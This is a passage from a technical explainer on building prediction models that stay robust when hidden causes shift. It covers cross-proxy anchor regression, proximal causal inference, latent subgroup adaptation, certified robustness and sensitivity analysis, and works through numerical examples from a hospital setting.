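Now suppose the hospital has a second proxy, Z = A + noise in Z, whose noise is independent of the noise in W. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty with a cross-proxy term. Writing R for the model's error Y − bᵀX, it is

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}[R\,W^\top]\;\mathbb{E}[Z\,W^\top]^{-1}\;\mathbb{E}[Z\,R].$$

With one hidden cause, this is λ · Cov(R, W) · Cov(R, Z) / Cov(W, Z). In the lab-result case, each of the three covariances is simple:

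1. R = (1 − b)A + noise, and the noise in W is unrelated to R, so Cov(R, W) = 1 − b.
2. For the same reason, Cov(R, Z) = 1 − b.
3. W and Z have only A in common, so Cov(W, Z) = Var(A) = 1.

The term is therefore λ(1 − b)², the same penalty that a recorded A would have given. At λ = 3 the weight is 0.8 and the limit is 1.80, which holds for every shift with E[A²] up to 4. The cross-proxy term divides by Cov(W, Z), which excludes the noise, while the one-proxy penalty divides by Var(W), which is 2 because it includes the noise.

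The same thing happens in general. If the error is R = cᵀA + u as before, and the proxies are W = MA + noise and Z = NA + noise with invertible matrices M and N, the product works out as

cᵀΣMᵀ · (NΣMᵀ)⁻¹ · NΣc = cᵀΣc,

where Σ = E[AAᵀ]. M and N cancel, so the developer needn't know how strongly each proxy reflects each cause, or in what units. One proxy can be in kilometres and the other in pounds, and one can rise with access while the other falls.

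Cov(R, Z) / Cov(W, Z) is the slope economists would get by using one noisy measurement as an instrument for another. It equals 1 − b, with no dilution from the noise.

In simulations by Oberst and colleagues, the one-proxy method protects less as the proxy gets noisier, while the cross-proxy method performs like anchor regression with A observed. These results confirm the algebra, but the simulated data satisfy every assumption.

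Very noisy proxies make the term hard to estimate from a sample. If both proxies have a reliability of 0.1, the correlation between them is 0.1. With 100 patients, the sampling error of that correlation is also about 0.1, so the estimated denominator could easily be close to zero or negative, which would make the penalty meaningless.

### What the proxies have to satisfy

The theorem requires the noise in each proxy to be independent of the noise in the other, of A, and of every noise term that affects X or Y. It also requires each proxy to respond to every direction of variation in A. Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet, because the two proxies must reflect the same causes but have unrelated errors.

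To see why every direction matters, let severity also depend on unstable housing. Write A₁ for lack of access and A₂ for housing instability, uncorrelated and each with variance 1:

X = A₁ + noise

Y = A₁ + A₂ + noise

If both W and Z measure only access, the cross-proxy term is still λ(1 − b)², the weight is 0.8 and the computed limit is 2.80. When the second moments of both causes rise to 4, the error is 5.80. The limit holds for changes in access alone, but the developer also named housing as a cause and has no protection against changes in it. Using W to measure only access and Z to measure only housing doesn't work either, because the formula divides by Cov(W, Z), which is then zero. The developer needs two measurements of access and two of housing.

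*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) addresses proxies that miss some of the variation in the hidden cause. In its motivating example, an inspector rates drones from several manufacturers but can't distinguish some levels of quality. The paper groups the values of the hidden cause that the proxy can't separate, and proves that the best predictor for a new manufacturer is still identifiable if the training manufacturers mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. The proof also assumes that the differences that matter for the outcome show up between groups. The result therefore doesn't apply to the housing example, where the proxies miss something that directly affects severity.

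Correlated noise is harder to notice. If the noise terms in W and Z have a correlation of 0.5, Cov(W, Z) rises from 1 to 1.5 and the penalty shrinks by a third. The guarantee then covers E[A²] only up to 3. The weight is 0.75 and the computed limit on the error is 1.75, but the error is 1.81 when E[A²] is 4. If the two noise terms are identical, the result is the same as with one proxy.

Nutrition researchers have struggled for years with proxies that share errors. They often check food questionnaires against interviews about what people ate in the past day. *Relative Validity and Reproducibility* lists memory, misjudged portion sizes and the wish to give a respectable answer as sources of error in both methods. According to *Measurement error adjustment in essential fatty acid intake*, such shared errors make the two methods appear to agree better than they do. For access to care, two questions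 from the same survey would be a poor pair of proxies. A survey answer and a distance calculated from the patient's address would be better, because the patient's memory doesn't affect the calculated distance.

The noise in a proxy can also be correlated with the noise in the outcome. For example, months since the last doctor's visit is a proxy for lack of access, but it also depends on health, because sick people go to the doctor more often. Suppose the noise in this proxy, W, has covariance −0.5 with the noise in Y, and Z is sound. Then Cov(R, W) is 0.5 − b instead of 1 − b, and the fitted weight is 0.65. The computed limit on the error is 1.39, but the actual error at E[A²] = 4 is 1.91. The limit is lower than the smallest error any weight can achieve even in training.

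A careful developer would notice that absurd limit, but with a single hidden cause there is a more systematic check. The developer finds the weight that makes the model's error uncorrelated with W, then does the same for Z. Two valid proxies must give the same weight. Here W gives 0.5 and Z gives 1, so something is wrong. The check misses errors that W and Z share only with each other, because it doesn't use Cov(W, Z). In the example with correlated errors, both proxies give a weight of 1 and pass.

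### Proximal causal inference

Using two proxies for a hidden cause is closely related to proximal causal inference, which estimates the effect of a treatment when a hidden variable influences both the treatment and the outcome. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) divides proxies into those on the treatment side and those on the outcome side. One example is a study of how antiretroviral drugs affect people with HIV. A count of immune cells is a treatment-side proxy because doctors used it to decide whom to treat, and it reflects the underlying state of the immune system with error. A cognitive test score can serve as an outcome-side proxy.

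In the linear version, the analyst first predicts the outcome-side proxy from the treatment and the treatment-side proxy, then regresses the outcome on the treatment and this prediction. Using the raw outcome-side proxy in the second step would generally leave a bias. As in the cross-proxy term, one proxy removes the effect of the other's noise.

The conditions are looser than those of the cross-proxy guarantee in one respect, because they allow a treatment-side proxy to directly affect the treatment and an outcome-side proxy to directly affect the outcome. The cross-proxy guarantee requires that no proxy directly affect X or Y. For example, if a long drive to the clinic delays care, distance is partly a cause of the disease, and its "noise" shows up in the model's error.

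Both approaches need proxies that are informative enough. In the proximal approach, this requirement is called completeness, and it means roughly that the proxies must vary with every aspect of the hidden variable. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses a heuristic in its simulations that each set of proxies should have at least as many dimensions as the hidden variable. Having enough dimensions is not sufficient on its own, because two copies of the same income question count as two dimensions but measure only income.

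Finding such proxies in real records is itself a research problem. *Contrastive Proxy Forests* (2026) learns them from detailed medical records by keeping only what the treatment-side and outcome-side records share, given the measured covariates. On hospital data, it was the only method tested whose estimate of warfarin's effect on stroke fell within the range found by randomised trials. This is encouraging, but the method assumes that the hidden variable is the only remaining link between the two kinds of record. If a recording habit affected both, the method would treat it as part of the hidden cause.

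Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, use proximal methods to adapt a predictive model to a new region where the hidden cause has a different distribution, without any recorded outcomes from that region. Oberst and colleagues' method needs no data from the new region, but it does need a limit on the shift. A hospital that knows where its model will be used and can collect data there has good reason to prefer adaptation. Oberst and colleagues' worst-case guarantee is for a developer who has to release the model before collecting such data.

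Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues concede that nobody can test their main assumptions without making others, but argue that experts can reason about them. For linear models, *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for the error in the estimated effect when the assumptions fail. A developer using the cross-proxy method can also allow for some failure by entering a larger λ. If at least two-thirds of the covariance between W and Z comes from A, and the other conditions hold, entering λ = 4.5 instead of 3 is enough to cover a fourfold rise.

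## What if the hidden cause is not a number, as with images and text?

A limit such as E[A²] ≤ 4 only makes sense if A is a number. The background of a photograph and the hospital that produced a clinical note are not numbers, and pixels and words are not linear functions of them. Researchers have tried three substitutes: descriptions of the cause written by people, membership in a hidden group, and factors that a neural network learns from data. Methods that use written descriptions give a limit on average loss over a set of shifts, as in the previous sections. Methods that use hidden groups find the best predictor for one new domain, and those that use learned factors mostly certify that individual predictions stay the same.

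### Asking people for the cause

Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, describe a model that learns from the general population that obesity predicts heart disease. It could do badly in a rehabilitation centre full of smokers, who are often underweight but still at high risk. Even if the records leave out smoking, a person who sees that a thin patient has heart disease can often guess it. The researchers therefore ask people to write down, for every training example, an additional reason why these features might go with this outcome. The notes stand in for A during training, and the finished model uses only X.

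The robustness set consists of subpopulations of the training data. If s is the smallest share of the data that a subpopulation may have, then no combination of X and A can become more than 1/s times as common as in training. Writing P for the training distribution of X and A, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{model}} \; \sup_{Q \,\le\, P/s} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,A)\sim Q}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid X, A]\,\big].$$

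With s = 0.2, smokers can become up to five times as common. The set excludes values of A that never occur in training, whereas anchor regression can extend to them. The method also assumes that P(Y | X, A) stays the same, so the named cause must account for all of the change in how X relates to Y.

Q may depend on X and A but not on Y. If it depended on Y, the worst subpopulation would consist of the model's mistakes, and no model could do well on it. If Q depended on X alone, the set would contain only covariate shifts, which exclude the rehabilitation centre.

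The annotators have to see the outcome Y as well as the input X. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Someone who sees the image with its label, 6, will write that it was rotated, while someone who sees only the image will take it for an ordinary 9. In general, a guess based on X alone adds no information about Y beyond what X provides, so P(Y | X, guess) equals P(Y | X), and the method protects only against covariate shift.

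Srivastava and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation about pregnancy, where the two features were the patient's own account of symptoms and a noisy clinical measurement. The training patients were mostly truthful, but 80% of the test patients lied. The model learned to rely on the clinical measurement when the simulated annotation of truthfulness took the outcome into account, but robustness did not improve when the annotation ignored the outcome.

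With free-text notes, almost every pair of image and note is unique, so one example isn't enough to estimate the average loss for its X and A. The method therefore assumes that examples with similar features and notes have similar average losses. It converts the notes into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and pools losses among neighbours, so that the worst case gives weight to regions where the loss is consistently high rather than to isolated errors.

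Notes record the cause imperfectly, and the paper proves a bound on how far the worst-case loss of a model trained on notes can exceed the lowest achievable, with the worst case taken over the true cause. One part of the bound measures distortion, which is small if notes that differ a lot describe causes that differ a lot. The other measures how far the notes for a given X and Y depart from what the true cause would have produced. This part is divided by s, so protecting a subpopulation of 5% multiplies the effect of annotation errors by 20. Annotators needn't name the cause correctly, as long as what they write varies with it. But calculating either part requires the true cause, so a developer who lacks it can't compute the bound.

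In the digit test, Srivastava and colleagues rotated 10% of the training images and covered part of another 10%, then tested a logistic regression on images that were all upside down. Crowdworkers saw 4,000 training images with their labels and described what had happened to each. Accuracy was 48% when training used their notes, 43% with standard training and 52% when training used the true transformation. Shuffling the notes between images reduced accuracy to 42%, so the content of the notes mattered. This was a favourable case, though, because the question told the workers to look for a transformation.

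The other test used New York police stops from 2003 to 2014. The model predicted whether a stop led to an arrest, using the officer's stated reasons, such as "furtive movements". Four-fifths of the training stops came from Manhattan, and all of the test stops came from Brooklyn. Crowdworkers, who were not told about location, suggested factors such as drug dealing or a racist caller. With these factors, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%, nearly half of the gain from using the true location.

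It is less clear that the notes supplied knowledge about location. A classifier could tell the two boroughs apart with 61.3% accuracy from the officers' observations, 64.8% when it also had the words in the notes, and 65.9% when it had the arrest outcome instead of the notes. The annotators had seen that outcome, so their notes may partly have repeated it. Shuffling the notes removed the gain here too, but it also broke their link to the outcome. Language models could now write such notes far more cheaply, but they would also have to see the outcome, so their notes could repeat it too.

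### Working out how hidden groups have shifted

Now let A be membership of one of a few groups, such as patients with good and poor access to care. X can be anything, including an image. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, assume that everything works the same way within each group in every hospital, and that only the groups' shares differ. If the training data include A, the best predictor for a new hospital is

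$$P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X) \;\propto\; \sum_i P(Y \mid X, A=i)\; P(A=i \mid X)\; \frac{P_{\text{new}}(A=i)}{P(A=i)}.$$

Only the last ratio requires information about the new hospital, and X alone can provide it. Suppose 10% of the training patients have poor access. A classifier flags 90% of them and 20% of the others from their features, so it flags 27% overall. In the new hospital it flags 62%. If p is the share with poor access there, then

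0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.62,

which gives p = 0.6. Consider a patient whose features implied a 25% chance of poor access in training, and whose risk of disease is 50% with poor access and 10% with good access. In the training hospital the correct prediction was 20%. In the new hospital, the chance that this patient has poor access is 82%, and the correct prediction is 43%. Nobody there had to record access or outcomes.

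If the training data don't include A either, the developer has to recover the groups first. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do this with two additional training variables. One is a proxy W, such as the region where a patient lives. The other is a concept, a readable summary that carries all of X's influence on Y within a group, such as a doctor's note on whether an infection has spread.

When all the variables are categories, the argument works as follows. Take patients with the same value of the concept, and tabulate how often each value of X occurs with each value of W. Call this table T. Then make a table T_y that counts only the patients with outcome y. Within a group, X, W and Y are unrelated once the concept is fixed, so both tables are sums with one term per group:

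$$T = \sum_i \pi_i\, x_i w_i^\top, \qquad T_y = \sum_i r_i\, \pi_i\, x_i w_i^\top .$$

Here π_i is the group's share, x_i and w_i are the distributions of X and W within it, and r_i is its probability of outcome y. The tables differ only in the factor r_i, so the eigenvalues of T⁻¹T_y are the r_i, and its eigenvectors determine the w_i. Once the developer knows the proxy's distribution in each group, the other distributions follow from linear equations. The method recovers the groups in no particular order, but the order doesn't affect the best predictor because its formula sums over the groups.

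The argument fails if two groups have the same risk, if X or W has fewer values than there are groups, or if X affects Y other than through the concept. Since A is hidden, the developer usually can't test whether any of these is the case.

The paper tests the approach only on simulated data. In the main simulation, one group grew from 10% to 90% of the population, and the proxy was very noisy. Scores measure how well each model ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The unadapted model scored 0.69, an adapted neural network 0.81, and adaptation using the true groups 0.92. A correction for covariate shift scored 0.33, so wrongly assuming covariate shift was much worse than not adapting at all. A neural network without the assumed causal structure scored 0.67, no better than the unadapted model.

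Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, do without the concept. They assume instead that, for each group, some patients have features that almost give their membership away. Among such patients, the proxy is distributed almost exactly as it is in the group as a whole, and this fixes the solution. If η is the level of certainty that every group reaches for at least some patients, the error in P(A | X) is at most a constant times

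(1 − η) / (2η − 1).

This ratio is zero at η = 1 and 0.125 at η = 0.9. At η = 0.6 it is 2, which is useless as a limit because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. Prashant and colleagues prove that η approaches 1 as the number of features grows, provided each new feature helps to distinguish the groups. That may be realistic for images and long records, but it does not hold in the previous section's Gaussian counterexample, where no value of X determines A.

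They tested the method on US census data in which one group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. Only one of their three tests with proxies used real ones. In that test, disability was the hidden cause, and public insurance and independent living were the proxies. The method predicted employment with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for standard training and 70.2% for a rival method that was given the true groups during training. The gain was larger for predicting long commutes, from 55.2% to 65.8%, with the state hidden and an artificial proxy.

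Tsai and colleagues avoid recovering the groups. In the hospital example, suppose the proxy is a yes/no question to which 90% of patients with poor access answer yes, and 20% of the others. Each yes scores 0.557 and each no scores −0.014. The average score is then 0.5 among patients with poor access and 0.1 among the others. These averages equal the two groups' risks of disease, so the average score also equals the risk in any mixture of the groups. Among new patients with the features described above, 77% would answer yes, and their average score is 0.43, as before.

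These scores form a bridge function. The developer finds it by requiring the average score to match the average outcome in sets of training patients with different mixes of groups. This works for any kind of hidden cause, including a continuous one, but the developer also needs proxies and concepts from the new domain. Several training domains can replace the concepts if A consists of groups and there are at least as many domains as groups. For a continuous A, no finite number of domains is always enough. Tsai and colleagues construct a case in which a function satisfies the requirement in every training domain but fails in a new one.

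| Method | Training data | Data from the new domain | Hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | X, Y, proxy, concept | X | Groups |
| Tsai and colleagues, with concepts | X, Y, proxy, concept | X, proxy, concept | Any kind |
| Tsai and colleagues, several domains | X, Y, proxy from each domain | X, proxy | Groups |
| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | X, Y, proxy | X | Groups that X sometimes reveals |
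| Prashant and colleagues, several domains | X from each domain, Y from one | X | Groups that X sometimes reveals |

These methods all adapt a model to one shift that has already happened, so they give the new hospital no limit on the model's error under the next shift. If the share of patients with poor access later falls from 60% to 10%, the correct prediction for the patient in the example falls from 43% back to 20%, and the hospital has to adapt the model again.

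However, recovered groups could support a guarantee. A fixed model's average loss is the average of its losses in the groups, weighted by their shares. If the loss is 0.3 for patients with poor access and 0.1 for the others, and at most 60% of patients will have poor access, the average loss is at most 0.22. This bound holds for every shift within that limit and doesn't require linear equations. The developer would still have to estimate the loss in groups that nobody observed, and any error in recovering the groups would affect the bound.

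### When the source of a text predicts its label

Text often contains traces of where it came from. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site selected training notes that were likely to contain such mentions, so the model can treat acronyms that site tends to use as evidence of substance abuse. When the site later sends ordinary notes, the model flags substance abuse too often.

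Tan and colleagues call this provenance shift, in which the source A affects both the text and the label, and P(Y | A) changes. In the hospital example, P(Y | A) was fixed but the shares of the groups changed. A robustness set that allows only the shares to change would miss provenance shift, because each site may contribute as many notes as before.

Full invariance provides a guarantee for this case. A model is fully invariant if, among documents with the same true label, its predictions have the same distribution at every source. Changing how labels are distributed across sources then cannot change the average loss, provided that the overall frequency of each label and the kind of text each source produces for a given label stay the same. Training for this property requires a record of each document's source. Tan and colleagues say it is impossible to identify the shift if the source is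 hidden and has no proxy.

Even with the source recorded, current methods have difficulty achieving this invariance. In the experiments, positive labels were four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the researchers reversed the ratio for the test. They measured each model's accuracy on the group of documents where it did worst.

| Training method | Drug abuse in notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
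|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Discarding data to balance labels across sources | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Best of the more elaborate methods, by average | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |

Most of the more elaborate methods, many of them designed to learn invariant features, scored within two points of standard training on average. Discarding data removes the correlation before the model can learn it, which seems to be easier than making a model ignore it. But discarding data gets harder with many sources, some of them small, and the experiments had only two sources and two labels. Accuracy also fell almost linearly as the test ratio moved away from the training ratio. A developer could use this trend to forecast performance under a stated shift, though it is an empirical pattern and not a proven limit.

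### Certifying against changes in learned factors

If nobody can name the cause or find a proxy, a neural network might learn it from the data. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, allow the same kind of shift as Oberst and colleagues, in which only the distribution of an unobserved common cause changes. That cause links the label to an irrelevant aspect of the image, such as its colour. Their network learns a representation with a stable part, which it uses in the same way in every training domain, and an unstable part, which it uses differently in each.

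If the network has correctly separated the stable features from the changing ones, the two are independent among images with the same label. Training enforces a weaker form of this condition, which is necessary but not sufficient for a correct separation. The condition is also symmetric, so shape and colour satisfy it whichever one the network treats as stable. Only differences between the training domains can show which one is stable.

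The stable part was 70% accurate on digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test. Standard training reached 28%, and a model using only shape could have reached 75%. For tumour images from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 71% to 78%, but on sketches it fell from 65% to 62%. Jiang and Veitch suspect the training domains (photographs, cartoons and paintings) weren't diverse enough, since they all had colour. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

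Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, do prove a guarantee, of a kind that comes from research on adversarial attacks. A certificate shows that a classifier's prediction for one particular input stays the same under every change up to a certain size. Their method adds random noise to the learned factors many times and takes the most common prediction. The certified size is

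$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big),$$

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.12 and probabilities of 99% and 1%, it is 0.28. The encoder, which turns pixels into factors, never increases the distance between two images, so the certificate also covers changes to the pixels.

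On coloured digits like those above, the method correctly classified and certified 53% of test images at size 0.25, against at most 10.5% for four other certified methods, none of which was designed for a change of domain. Recolouring a whole digit changes the image by far more than 0.25, so the certificates do not cover the shift in the experiment. Protection against that shift comes from the training method, which looks for factors with the same relation to the label in every training domain, and from an assumption that this relation will hold everywhere. The theorem does extend to new domains in the sense that two images with the same learned factors get the same prediction and the same certificate, but this is true of any classifier that uses only those factors.

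### What ties a learned factor to a real cause?

A generative model provides a more direct link, because it can turn a clean image into a shifted one. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) use generators that have learned changes such as fog or shear (slanting). The generator G takes an image x and a list of numbers z that controls the change. The robustness set for x contains every G(x, z) with z no larger than δ. They join the generator to the classifier and try to prove that no permitted z changes the prediction.

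Their verifier replaces the curved functions in the network with simpler bounds that contain them. If the label is safe under these bounds, it is safe in the real network. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it checks whether the real network also fails there. If the network doesn't fail, the verifier tightens the bounds around that point and tries again. The table gives the number of images it certified out of 100 that the classifier had labelled correctly.

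| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, handwritten digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear, handwritten digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog, small colour photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the verifier may have reached its 20-minute limit. In a comparison of training methods under shear, two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on shifted digits, 79% and 80%. But at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could certify 37% of images for one and 74% for the other. So good accuracy on a sample of shifted images is weak evidence about the worst case in the set.

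These proofs cover only the shifts that the generator can produce, which may differ from those in the real world. Earlier theory shows that a well-trained generator can, with high probability, come close to a real shifted image, but the robustness proofs don't cover the remaining difference. Choosing δ is also hard because its value has meaning only inside one generator, so nobody can look up whether next winter's fog will exceed δ = 0.2. Wu and colleagues recommend that people inspect the generated images and the counterexamples, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the advice.

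Tests of this approach have been slow to move beyond simple images. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included verification against learned shifts, but the task still used a handwritten-digit classifier under shear. More recent work often starts from large pretrained networks. Emmanouilidis, Ding and Nguyen prove in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) that if the learned factors only approximately follow a mixture of Gaussians, certified accuracy drops by a limited amount that depends on how close the approximation is. This result covers errors in the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't establish that any factor corresponds to a cause.

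Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use language to make that connection. A vision-language model represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space and labels an image by finding the nearest caption. The developer specifies a shift with two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The method rotates the part of the image's vector that lies in the plane defined by these captions and leaves the rest unchanged. The similarity to each label then follows a simple wave, so the method can calculate exactly where the prediction changes. The method needs no generator and no additional data for each new shift.

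In that example, the prediction stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the rotation and then becomes "samosa". The calculation is exact, but it assumes that similarity to a caption measures how triangular the object is. A real gyoza folded into a triangle might be elsewhere in the space. The images nearest to the fully rotated vector were samosas, so the new label may be right. A certificate that the prediction won't change is useful only as long as the correct answer doesn't change.

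Concept-bottleneck classifiers first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a label, so their certificates can be stated in terms that people can read. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) flips concepts at random to certify a classifier against changes in them, and compares this with certificates in a generator's latent space. It also counts how many predicted concepts change when the generator alters an image. That count includes both real changes in the image and the concept predictor's mistakes, so a concept with a familiar name may still poorly measure what it is named after.

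## How large a shift should be called plausible?

Every limit so far holds for a set of shifts that somebody chose. In the lab-result case, no theorem shows that E[A²] will stay at or below 4. If the developer chooses the set carelessly, the guarantee can be true but useless.

Anchor regression also limits which shifts the developer can specify. It stretches the training variation of A by the same factor in every direction, and the set of allowed shifts stays centred on the training average. But a developer who knows that two clinics will close next year expects access to get worse by a roughly known amount, and has little reason to guard equally against an improvement.

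### Aiming at an expected shift

Oberst and colleagues extend the method to forecasts of this kind. In targeted anchor regression, the developer supplies an expected mean μ and covariance Σ for the hidden cause after the shift. The model also gets an intercept b₀, which it didn't need while every average was zero. If the training data include A, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big] \;+\; c^\top(\Sigma-\Sigma_A)\,c \;+\; (c^\top\mu-b_0)^2 .$$

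Here Σ_A is the covariance of A in training, and c is again how much the model's error changes when A changes by one unit. The developer finds c by regressing the error on A. The second term replaces the training variation of A with the expected variation. The third term is the square of the average error that remains after the shift, and setting b₀ = cᵀμ makes it zero.

Oberst and colleagues prove that the objective is exactly the model's average squared error after a random shift with mean μ and covariance Σ. They also prove that the weights and intercept that minimise it give the lowest worst-case error when A can become μ + δ for any δ with E[δδᵀ] ⪯ Σ. If A is set to a fixed value, the allowed values form an ellipsoid around μ, so the developer can choose its centre and shape as well as its size. Ordinary anchor regression has μ = 0 and Σ = (1 + λ)Σ_A.

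In the lab-result case, suppose the developer expects A, the lack of access, to rise by 1.5 on average and keep its variance of 1. The best weight is still 0.5, because it depends only on the variances. At that weight, the higher lab readings raise the predictions by 0.75 while severity rises by 1.5, so the intercept must rise by 0.75 to make up the difference. The table compares this model with three others.

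| Model | Weight | Intercept | Error if A doesn't shift | Error if A rises by 1.5 | Error if A falls by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Targeted at the rise | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.06 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Targeted at an even chance of the rise | 0.61 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

If the forecast is right, the targeted model is as accurate as ordinary least squares was before the shift. If no shift occurs, it adds an unneeded 0.75 to every prediction, and its error is 2.06. The untargeted model with weight 0.8 is less accurate than the targeted one when the forecast is right, but its error hardly depends on whether the shift occurs or in which direction.

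The targeted model has the lower expected error of the two if the probability of the rise is above 59%, so the choice depends on the developer's confidence in the forecast. A developer who thinks the chance is about even can do better than either model. The objective accepts a random shift, so μ and Σ can describe the uncertainty about the rise. An even chance of no change or a rise of 1.5 gives A a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 1.56, and the model fitted to those values has an error of 1.61 whether or not the rise happens. This model gives up some protection against an improvement in access, which the developer has ruled out.

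The targeted objective equals the worst-case loss only when the intercept is right, whereas the ordinary anchor objective equals it for any weights. For example, ordinary least squares with no intercept has a targeted objective of 2.06, but its error is 2.81 when A becomes 2.5 for everyone, a shift that the ellipsoid includes.

If A is missing from the training data, two proxies are enough here too. The developer states the expected mean and variance of one proxy, W, in its own units, such as kilometres to the nearest clinic. The other proxy keeps the noise in W from diluting the estimate of c. With only one proxy, the noise weakens the correction. At a reliability ratio of 0.5, for example, a forecast that W will rise by 1.5 gives an intercept of 0.375, half the required value, and the error after the shift is 1.64, not the computed 1.50.

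### Judgement, past variation and data from the new place

Expert judgement is the most direct source for μ and Σ, and when a cause depends on policy it may be the only one. But "access to care" as a single variable has no natural unit, and its variance of 1 in these examples is only a convention, so an expert can only express a shift in it as a multiple of the training variation or in the units of a proxy. Even then, the estimate may be little more than a guess. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) notes, for a related problem, that it is hard to justify a range for the strength of a hidden cause when nobody has outside knowledge of it.

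Developers with data from several environments can use past variation to choose λ. They leave out one environment at a time, fit the model to the rest with different values of λ, and keep the value that predicts best in the environments left out. Oberst and colleagues did this with pollution records from five Chinese cities, using temperature as the proxy and seasons as the environments. They let λ range from 0 to 40. Of the 20 combinations of city and test season, eleven gave a λ of 0 and nine gave a λ of 40.

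Neither value is believable as a statement about the weather. λ = 40 would mean that temperatures are 6.4 times as spread out as in the training seasons, and λ = 0 would mean that they vary no more than they did in those seasons. The procedure selects the λ that predicts best, so the result also depends on everything else that differs between seasons, and three training seasons leave few combinations to average over. Tuning λ across hospitals has also proved difficult. A λ chosen this way may well improve predictions, but the developer shouldn't present it as a bound on how far the cause can move.

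Unlabelled data from the new setting (records without outcomes) can replace some guesswork with measurement. In the pollution study, Oberst and colleagues also took the mean and variance of temperature in the test season and targeted the model at them. This works if the developer knows which cause changed. Suppose the average lab result in a new hospital is 1.5 higher than in training. If access is worse there, the right intercept is 0.75. If the hospital's machine reads 1.5 too high, patients are no sicker than before, and the right intercept is −0.75. The lab results look the same in both cases, and a developer who picks the wrong explanation gets an error of 3.75 instead of 1.50. A proxy that doesn't depend on the machine, such as distance to a clinic, would show which explanation is right.

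### Comparing hidden causes with measured ones

Without a forecast or data from the new place, a developer can still argue that a hidden cause is probably no more important than the most important measured one. This argument comes from sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding, where researchers work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn an estimated effect.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, trace such analyses back to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and co-authors, which dealt with smoking. Sceptics had suggested that some hidden trait made people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that shares p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, and that the trait multiplies the risk of cancer by k. The risk of smokers relative to non-smokers is then

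(1 + (k − 1)p₁) / (1 + (k − 1)p₀),

which can't exceed p₁/p₀, however large k is. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among them. Nobody could point to a trait like that.

Cinelli and Hazlett do something similar for regressions. The bias from leaving out a variable is its association with the outcome multiplied by its imbalance between treated and untreated people. They express both as shares of the variation that the recorded variables leave unexplained, and summarise the result as a robustness value. If this value is 10%, a hidden cause that explains less than 10% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome can't account for the whole effect.

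A developer can also work backwards with a prediction model. If a hospital can accept an error of up to 2.00, ordinary least squares reaches that error when E[A²] is 3, and the model with weight 0.8 reaches it when E[A²] is 9. The expert then only has to judge whether E[A²] could plausibly rise that far, which is easier than naming the largest possible rise.

Benchmarking uses the measured variables as a reference point for judging whether 10% is a lot. Cinelli and Hazlett use a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes to peace than others. Wealth or political views might explain the difference. But the bombing was crude, and the attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers, although they singled out women for sexual violence. One can therefore argue that, within a village, no hidden cause was as closely related to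 who got hurt as gender was. If the finding would hold up against a hidden cause as strong as gender, it would also hold up against a weaker one.

The obvious way to benchmark is to look at the coefficient of a measured variable and assume that the hidden one has a similar coefficient. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that this can mislead even when the two variables are unrelated. Suppose a measured variable M and a hidden variable H are independent, each with variance 1, and

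treatment = M + H + noise

outcome = M + H + noise,

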